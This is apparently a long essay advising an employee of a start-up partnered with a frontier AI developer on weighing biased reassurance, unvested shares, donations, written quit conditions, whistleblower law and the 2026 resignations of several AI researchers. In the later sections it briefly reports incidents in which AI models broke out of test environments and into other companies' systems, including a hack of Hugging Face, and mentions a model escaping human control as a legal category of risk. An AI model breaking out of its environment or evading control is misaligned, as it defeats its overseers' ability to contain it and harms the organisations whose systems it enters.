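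In late 2025, a philosopher who had studied the risks of advanced AI for nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, left to join Anthropic and help write the principles that govern how its models behave. In a public explanation of the move, they put the chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and said that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. They thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, and that a particular job could be worth doing even at a harmful organisation.

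The philosopher planned to keep in touch with people of varied opinions, but had no strong reason to distrust their own future conclusions and so refused to promise never to move closer to the new colleagues' views. That position is sensible, and it is safer because the philosopher had published the old views in detail. If the philosopher later calls the risk small, anyone can ask which of the original arguments failed. An employee can get the same protection by writing a private page before the partnership starts, stating how likely they think a catastrophe is, why, and what evidence would change their estimate.

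Employees who stay can also consider how much evidence a colleague's reassurance provides. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that the partner's models are dangerous. Suppose also that colleagues whose bonuses depend on the partnership would call the models safe 95% of the time if they were safe, and 90% of the time if they weren't. Hearing one of them say so should lower the estimate only to about 19%. An independent engineer might call safe models safe 90% of the time, but dangerous ones safe only 30% of the time. The same reassurance from that engineer should lower the estimate from 20% to about 8%. If a year of friendly conversations at work has lowered the employee's estimate from 20% to 5%, most of the drop is probably due to familiarity, because ten colleagues who repeat one another provide little more evidence than the first one did.

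The employee can also compare how they see the partner with how they see its rivals. Reassuring evidence about AI in general should make all the developers look less dangerous. If the employee has become less worried about the partner but still thinks its rivals are reckless, they should be able to point to something the partner does differently. If they can't, the most likely explanation is that their view changed because the partner now helps to pay their salary.

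### Pay and unvested shares

Start-ups usually pay senior people partly in shares or options that vest, meaning the employee earns them gradually, often over four years, and loses any that haven't vested by leaving early. 80,000 Hours says some people at frontier developers stay longer than they think they should because of this pay, which is why people call it "golden handcuffs". In the survey that Mousicos reports, 40% gave fear of losing equity or vesting as a reason for staying silent, and 42% gave fear of an industry blacklist.

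A partnership can make leaving more expensive by raising the value of an employee's unvested shares. An employee whose shares are worth $400,000 on paper, vesting evenly over four years, has $150,000 unvested after two and a half years. If news of the partnership raises the company's value by half, that becomes $225,000, and the deal the employee opposed has made leaving $75,000 more expensive. But the company may never be sold or listed. If there is a one in five chance that the shares ever pay out at that price, the unvested ones are worth about $45,000 on average. Employees who don't do this calculation may stay an extra year for money they will probably never receive.

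The philosopher who joined Anthropic decided to accept its shares for now. They admitted that people who hold equity lose money when they put safety ahead of sales, but they wanted the freedom to donate, support family and fund their own projects. An Anthropic employee in the discussion had never noticed the shares affecting what they argued for at work, and suspected that friends, status and a stable job biased them far more. Someone pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Both may be right, and believing that friendship is the stronger influence is no reason to ignore the money.

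Owning shares can occasionally make an objector more persuasive. A colleague who says "this will cost me too" is harder to dismiss as someone with nothing to lose, and at a small company the founders know how many shares each person owns.

The employee should decide in advance how long they would wait for a vesting date once they have a reason to leave. Thirty days is reasonable. With a limit of six months, there will nearly always be another date worth waiting for, especially if the company grants new shares to people it wants to keep. Turner guessed that Google could have broken up a group of senior objectors by offering some of them retention bonuses of $15 million. A start-up can't pay that, but a promotion and a new share grant just after the signing could have the same effect, even if the founders mean it kindly.

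### Giving part of the pay away

Some people stay in a job they have doubts about and donate part of their salary. In the 2022 discussion, one participant responded to a colleague who justified such work by its high pay. The participant said that being aware of the problem wasn't enough, and that the colleague should give some of the money to alignment research or to campaigns for regulation. The participant thought that donating even 1% of income would probably make up for the harm of work as remote from frontier AI as writing compilers.

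Others regard the donations as an excuse. In the discussion that Eevee started, a commenter, Habryka, said that doing capabilities work to earn money for donations would be, in his view, "even more reprehensible" than what Sam Bankman-Fried did. Bankman-Fried took money from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and gave some of it to charity. Another commenter thought this was far too strong because the effects of capabilities work are so uncertain. Habryka then conceded that the average capabilities researcher does less harm than Bankman-Fried did. His judgement concerns people who build frontier AI and should not be applied to someone who writes image recognition software for factories.

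The advocate who told people to quit the developers made a better objection. When someone suggested that quitting could cut a person's donations by $100,000 a year, she answered that such people could earn similar salaries elsewhere. Donations count in favour of staying only if the employee couldn't make them from another job. Suppose they earn $180,000, could earn $160,000 elsewhere, and give away 10% in either case. Only $2,000 of the $18,000 they give each year then depends on staying.

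Whether $2,000 is enough again depends on how much the developer's sales add to the risk of extinction. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, donating the extra money saves 0.4 lives a year. In the earlier worked example, an equal share of the firm's payments came to 0.024 expected deaths per employee if a year of the developer's sales adds a thousandth of a percentage point to the risk, but 24 if it adds a whole point. The donation more than offsets 0.024 deaths but falls far short of offsetting 24. Even giving away the whole $20,000 difference in salary would save only four lives. Donating is therefore not enough if the employee thinks the added risk is large, which is when they would most want to offset it.

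Donating also doesn't remove complicity, because someone who believes they are helping with a grave wrong is still helping even if they give money elsewhere.

Promises to donate later need particular care. An Anthropic employee said they had legally pledged half their shares to charity but had not yet been able to sell any. A critic saw no point in being a rich philanthropist if the world ended before the money was spent. A binding pledge is much better evidence of sincerity than a vague intention, but someone who plans to give away company shares still has a reason to want the company to do well. The start-up employee can avoid this by giving from their salary every month, starting now. If they wouldn't do that, donations shouldn't count as a reason to stay.

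### Written conditions for quitting

80,000 Hours advises people at AI developers to keep friends outside the company and avoid talking only to people whose incomes depend on its success. The start-up employee should choose at least two such friends, one who fears AI and one who thinks that fear is exaggerated. Neither should own shares in the start-up. They only need to know what the employee believed at the start and ask about it, which doesn't require seeing anything confidential.

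The employee also needs savings. Someone who spends $5,000 a month and might need six months to find work should have $30,000. Saving $1,500 a month, they would need 20 months, which is longer than the first year of the contract. They could get there sooner by saving every raise that follows the deal instead of moving to a more expensive flat. One of the surveyed experts told people to keep asking whether their decisions will make it harder to switch jobs, and taking on a large mortgage is a common example of such a decision.

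The employee should schedule a review every six months and an extra one before the last day on which the company can give notice to its partner. At each review, they reread the original page with one of the two friends and list what they themselves have changed by staying. If the list is empty at two reviews in a row, influence is no longer a reason to stay, though friendship or money may be.

Finally, the employee should write down the events that would make them leave. For a firm that has just signed, the list might look like this:

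1. The company lets the partner train its general models on product images, customer files or staff messages, whether by signing an amendment or by missing the deadline to opt out of a new policy.
2. A manager assigns the employee to work on the partner's general models, and 30 days after a written objection has not offered them other work.
3. The company agrees to use only the partner's models, or commits to spend money with the partner for more than two further years.
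4. The partner acquires shares in the company, a seat on its board or the first right to buy it.
5. The partner releases a new frontier model without the safety report its own published policy requires, and the company renews the contract anyway.

Not every item has to mean resignation. In the discussion of the 2025 post, one person suggested separating yellow lines, which make you seriously reconsider, from red lines, which you have promised to act on. An employee who mainly objects to taking part would make the first two items red. One who worries more about the race might also make the third red, and treat the fourth as yellow until they know how much control the partner has gained. Either employee should write down a deadline for acting on each red line, such as handing in notice within 30 days, or starting a job search that week if they don't yet have enough savings to quit.

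An employee can check every event on the list by reading a document or asking a founder a direct question. A condition such as "the partner starts behaving irresponsibly" would be useless, because after two years of gradual change the employee's idea of what counts as irresponsible would have changed too. In 2018, Hassabis and Jeff Dean were among more than 5,000 people who pledged to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither resigned in protest when Google signed its Pentagon contract. A signatory could argue that Google was supplying a general model, not a weapon. Turner rejects this argument and thinks such a signatory should explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, admit to no longer holding it, or quit. If the pledge had been to leave if Google sold AI to an army without binding limits on its use, there would have been much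 less room to argue about whether it applied.

Hassabis makes the serious objection that people who set strict rules years in advance will probably set the wrong ones. The partner might publish a much better safety policy that makes the fifth condition pointless, or a harmless investment of 1% might trigger the fourth. Turner replies that a principle is meant to bind you before you are tempted to find an exception. The employee can respect both points by changing the list only at a scheduled review, with one of the outside friends present, and never changing a condition after the event it covers has happened or the founders have proposed it.

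The founders should hear about the first two conditions right away. They control both events, and may not realise that a routine amendment or a change of team would lead a senior colleague to leave.

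## Leaving, quietly or in public

Suppose that eight months into the partnership, a manager assigns the start-up employee to work on the partner's general models and won't offer other work. The employee had written this down as one of their conditions for quitting. They now have to work out when they can afford to leave and decide how much to say about why.

### The earliest affordable date

The table estimates that date for an employee who spends $5,000 a month, has saved $18,000 and expects to need six months to find another job. After leaving, they would also pay about $800 a month for health insurance, since US employers normally stop contributing. Their unvested shares are worth $225,000 on paper, as in the earlier example. The shares vest at $12,500 a month for another 18 months and have a one in five chance of ever paying out at their paper value.

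| | Spending as now | Spending $1,000 a month less |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly costs after leaving | $5,800 | $4,800 |
| Savings needed for six months | $34,800 | $28,800 |
| Added to savings each month until then | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Earliest affordable date | In 12 months | In 5 months |
| Unvested shares lost, on paper | $75,000 | $162,500 |
| Unvested shares lost, on average | $15,000 | $32,500 |

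An employee who spends less can leave seven months earlier, because they save faster and need less. Doing so forfeits an average of $17,500 more in shares, or $2,500 for each month. Someone who thinks the work could help kill a great many people will probably give that up gladly.

The length of the job search matters even more. Someone who expected to find work within three months would need only $17,400 and could leave now, so employees may want to talk to a few recruiters before settling on a figure. An employee who finds the next job first can leave as soon as it starts and use little of their savings.

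Start-up employees often hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Many plans give people who leave only about 90 days to buy their vested shares. If that costs $15,000, it takes money that would cover more than two and a half months of living expenses, and given the odds above, the employee will probably never recover it by selling the shares at the hoped-for price. US states also tend to refuse unemployment benefit to people who resign without what the state considers good cause, and a moral objection to a business partner may not qualify.

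A work visa can limit how long an employee has to search for a job, whatever their budget. A worker on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled staff, generally has at most 60 days after the job ends to find a new employer willing to sponsor them, change to another immigration status or leave the country. That is too short for a six-month search, so they need a signed offer before giving notice. They should also ask an immigration lawyer how a move would affect any application for permanent residence. Until they have an offer, asking for a transfer within the company is safer than resigning.

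### What a former employee may say

Most technology workers sign a confidentiality agreement, which covers information they learn at work and usually continues after they leave. If the start-up has announced its partnership, a former employee can normally say they left because of it and explain why they think it speeds up the race. They can't reveal the price, the minimum commitment or what the partner's engineers said in meetings. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism based entirely on public facts.

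Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign although nearly $2 million in vested equity was at stake. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the practice.

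Kokotajlo's case shows that vested shares aren't always safe. An employee should read the share plan well before resigning and look for any clause that lets the company cancel vested shares or buy them back cheaply. If the exit papers contain a new promise, the employee should ask what happens if they don't sign, and have a lawyer check the answer.

A company may also offer severance pay in return for a promise not to criticise it. A payment of $20,000 would cover nearly three and a half months of the higher costs in the table, and someone with few savings could reasonably accept. But they should first decide whether they want to speak publicly. If so, they can ask for an exception for discussing AI safety and the company's announced partnerships.

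### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain authorities, but give little help to someone who objects to a lawful business deal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections didn't help them, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

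California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly fixed this for developers' own staff. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not retaliate against certain employees who reasonably believe its activities pose a catastrophic risk and report it to the authorities or to someone inside the company who can act. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove to a high standard that it would have dismissed them anyway.

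The new protection doesn't extend to employees of a developer's customers or partners. The law counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a start-up with a small image recognition model falls far below that. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* noted that by late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have passed the threshold. The law may therefore exclude some companies that most people would call frontier developers.

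It also leaves out many people who work for the developers. An employee who reports a catastrophic risk that involves no lawbreaking is protected only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear how many jobs this includes. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, and it must arise in one of a few listed ways, such as a model escaping human control.

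A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft of the state's AI law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that consultants and outside auditors have no protection either. An engineer whom the start-up lends to its partner would probably lack protection too, even if they sat beside protected staff and saw the same test results.

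The start-up employee would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers employees in every industry. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 keeps that protection and creates new violations to report. If an employee of a partner company learned that a large developer had published a materially false statement about catastrophic risk and told the state's attorney general, the older law would probably protect them from their own employer.

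It wouldn't protect them if they reported that a lawful model might kill everyone. New York's law is broader, since it also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Neither California law protects a post on social media. The maximum government fine for retaliation in California is $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That is trivial for a large developer, though an employee can also sue for damages.

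The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, might fill some of the gap. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger even if nobody had broken a law. Its text, as published by U.S. Congress, defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a worker, so it could cover the start-up, although commentators usually describe it as a bill for the staff of AI companies. A court might still have to decide whether a danger created by a business partner counts. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that Grassley had tried to fast-track the bill in September and that it was still pending.

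### Four departures in 2026

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned in early 2026 after the company announced that it would make its models available inside the US Defense Department's secure computer systems. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her view that AI has an important role in national security. But she thought OpenAI had announced the agreement before properly defining the limits. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that could kill without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

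OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that some analysts found wide loopholes in the language. Nobody seems to have publicly linked any change in the contract to Kalinowski's resignation.

Kalinowski's reason for leaving is close to the one the start-up employee might have, because she accepted the partnership's general purpose but objected to how the company entered it. A company can usually meet such an objection by waiting a few weeks before it signs, but after that an employee has much less to ask for. Kalinowski said she would take some time off and then keep building "responsible physical AI", so she didn't treat one bad deal as a reason to leave the field.

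Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026, in the week the company started testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted. OpenAI's rules required clear labels on advertisements and forbade any influence on answers, but she worried that later versions might break them because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. She expected the first advertisements to follow the rules, and she didn't think advertising was immoral.

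She also proposed alternatives. Businesses that use AI to do work they once paid people for could pay a surcharge to subsidise everyone else's access. If OpenAI did sell advertising, an independent board could have binding authority over how it used people's conversations, or a trust with a legal duty to users could control the data. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* called the warning valid but left open whether anyone was hearing it.

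Hitzig's reasoning applies well to a partnership whose first contract is harmless. The start-up's founders may sincerely intend to keep the image data out of the partner's training runs. But after two years of lower computing prices and joint sales, they would have more to lose by refusing a request for the data than they do now. Someone who resigns over the first contract for this reason is acting on a forecast, and the founders can fairly ask whether a stronger clause would change that forecast.

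Jacob Coxon, who was 27, left because of the race between AI developers. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years at OpenAI and then four months at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he wrote on X that the two companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought that staff at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to build it first because no rival would be as responsible.

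The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He was therefore acting partly on a forecast, which had some support from recent incidents in which AI models had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. He described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually snapped.

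Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which made it hard to accuse him of exaggerating the power of the company's technology to raise its value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but these gave him a reason to keep quiet, since he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. An employee of an AI-adjacent company who gives up shares can mention this to counter the same accusation.

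Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Fortune (2026) observed that more senior people had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023, and attributed the difference this time to the posts' reach and a more receptive political climate. A reporter who covers AI complained in Fortune (2026) that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Coxon did specifically ask researchers at the developers to consider calling for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

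Sofia Liguori tried to change her employer before she left. She joined Google DeepMind in 2023 and used machine learning to help electricity grids route power more efficiently. According to HR NEWS, she learned about Google's contract with the Israeli government when, in 2024, the company fired American employees who had protested against it. During her maternity leave, she considered not going back. Then a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons introduced her to people organising a union at DeepMind, and she stayed another year to help them.

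In February 2026, she helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's London office. In April, the day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon, she began using sick leave and holiday to stop working. She eventually decided petitions weren't enough, and said the staff should have gone on strike. Her last day was October 20.

Liguori said she couldn't promote AI as a benefit to humanity while her company was "complicit in a genocide" in Gaza. Israel rejects the charge of genocide, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is harming civilians. Liguori thought attention to rogue AI distracted people from what executives were choosing to do now, whereas Coxon's main fear was a future superintelligence.

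Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026) quotes at length from Liguori's farewell letter. She wrote that she could no longer enter the office without overwhelming disgust. She had felt pressure to deny who she was or keep it to her private life, and thought no job was worth that. Bernard Williams would have called this a reason of integrity. Although her own work was about as far from weapons as image recognition for factories is from frontier AI, she left because of what the rest of the company was doing.

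Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that she spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her employment contract. Someone leaving a start-up might not be able to do the same safely. Google would get more bad publicity from suing a former employee over military AI than it got from the interview, but hardly anyone would notice a small company suing a former engineer.

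All four of these people worked for frontier developers. Nobody who left an AI-adjacent company over its close ties with a developer appears to have published a detailed account of the decision. People may have left for this reason without saying so publicly. Someone who leaves a small software company has no journalists asking why, may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and may want a reference. Without such accounts, there is no record of how these companies responded, whether the partnerships changed, or whether the people who left later thought they had been right.

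### What departures do to those who stay

OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 in less than a year. During that time it lost many of its most safety-minded staff, including Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling superintelligent AI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported in June 2024 that most employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. The departures didn't stop OpenAI from hiring, though it might have grown faster without them.

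The resignations probably did change who was left to object. Suppose that 80 of the 770 employees would have opposed a reckless launch, that half of these left, and that one in 20 new employees shared their concerns. By the time the company had 1,700 staff, about 89 would have been willing to object, slightly more than before but only 5% of the staff instead of 10%. If nobody had left, the share would still have fallen to about 7%, so on these invented numbers rapid hiring reduced it more than the resignations did. Departures matter more at a 90-person start-up that hires slowly, where one resignation among five people who object to the partnership would remove a fifth of the opposition.

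A resignation can also encourage objectors who stay to speak up. After Coxon's posts, one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public," according to The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, added that more senior employees were more worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke up in the same week, and a former OpenAI employee, Pamela Mishkin, announced a group to help AI staff hold their companies to their safety commitments.

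Coxon's resignation probably prompted Hubinger and Marks's comments, since they were replying to him. Its effect on their bosses is much harder to know. Altman's remarks to his staff and Amodei's essay, which both favoured a slowdown, came within four days of Coxon's posts. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed too, a rare consensus among rivals.

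The executives had other reasons to say this in September. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed similar break-ins by its own models. The two companies' announcements came about a week apart. Over a thousand of the developers' employees had already signed the July petition. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post favouring both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all developers on September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have caused it.

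Politics and money may have mattered too. Members of Congress had introduced bills on auditing AI developers and shutting down dangerous systems, and on September 3 two other members announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligence. An executive who expects regulation has good reason to help shape it and to ask that it also bind competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant disclosing serious risks to investors. But they feared that agreeing to slow down together would break antitrust law, and that Chinese companies would overtake them.

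Coxon probably affected the timing. Altman and Amodei had both warned of the dangers years earlier, and they knew how worried their researchers were, but now the public was also waiting for an answer. Their actions are less impressive than their statements. On August 28, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, and neither it nor Anthropic promised to slow down alone. Two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The House of Representatives had only one week left before its election break.

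Resignations at Google had even less visible effect. In May 2026, current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that threats to resign no longer influenced the company as they had in 2018. Alex Turner left over the Pentagon contract in June, and Andreas Kirsch and Liguori followed in October. There is no sign that Google has changed the contract since.

Turner says he couldn't do any more work once the company had signed, and he hadn't joined another AI company when he wrote the essay. His criticism of staying to have influence is strong, but his leaving didn't win a binding safeguard either. He seems to accept this, since he thinks society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws, and can't rely on ethical individuals to stand firm.

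The departure that most helped the union at DeepMind may have been that of the colleague who introduced Liguori to its organisers. Accounts of Liguori's resignation don't name this colleague. After the colleague left, Liguori spent a year doing what the colleague no longer could. This is the opposite of the problem Hirschman described, in which the strongest critics leave and the organisation loses their criticism.

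### How to leave a small company

A quiet exit protects references and friendships, and it is enough for someone who only wants to stop taking part. But the founders will learn nothing from it if they think the employee left for better pay. The employee can avoid this by telling them the real reason in person and then confirming it in a short email. A founder who has to replace a senior engineer will probably discuss the departure with the investors, and without the email may leave out the real reason because it is awkward.

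A letter to colleagues has to be specific, because it reaches the people who will do the work after the employee has gone. Mrinank Sharma's farewell letter to his colleagues at Anthropic, which he also posted on X, was two pages long, with footnotes. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that the letter warned of several interconnected crises and that Sharma planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. Gizmodo called the letter "extreme vagueposting" and could tell only that he was deeply concerned about "something". Colleagues who knew Sharma may have understood him better, but a letter like that gives readers nothing to ask their managers for.

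The start-up employee could write something more useful in a few lines:

> I'm leaving because the company assigned me to improve our partner's general AI models and had no other work for me. I believe such models could become extremely dangerous. I have no objection to our own products. The contract comes up for review in March, and I hope some of you will ask to keep our images out of the partner's training data.

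This names the decision, separates it from work that colleagues are proud of, and gives them a date. The employee should check that every recipient is allowed to know about the review, and leave out terms that are confidential even inside the company. Before the last day, they should also find someone who wants to keep the data and is willing to take their place at the review, even if that person doesn't share their fear of AI.

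Fear may stop colleagues from replying. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that Liguori told the BBC people at DeepMind were "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk", although Google says it has strict policies against retaliation. Speaking to likely allies privately is kinder than naming them in the letter or expecting them to agree in front of the founders.

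For most people in the start-up employee's position, a public statement is not the best option. Coxon had an enormous audience because he had worked for two famous companies and spoke when the public was already alarmed. A post about a partnership between a developer and an unknown software firm might reach a few hundred people, many of them the firm's customers. It would have little effect on the developer, but the start-up could lose business and the employee's friends could lose their jobs. Going public makes more sense if the company is misleading its customers about who receives their data, but even then the employee should usually talk to a lawyer or a regulator first.

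A less damaging way to speak in public is to publish an anonymous account some months after leaving. The account could disguise both companies and explain what the employee asked for, what the founders granted and whether the employee regrets leaving. A lawyer should check it against the confidentiality agreement. The employee who asked the forum in 2023 how others had handled this decision never got such an account, and it would help the next person more than another warning about superintelligence.
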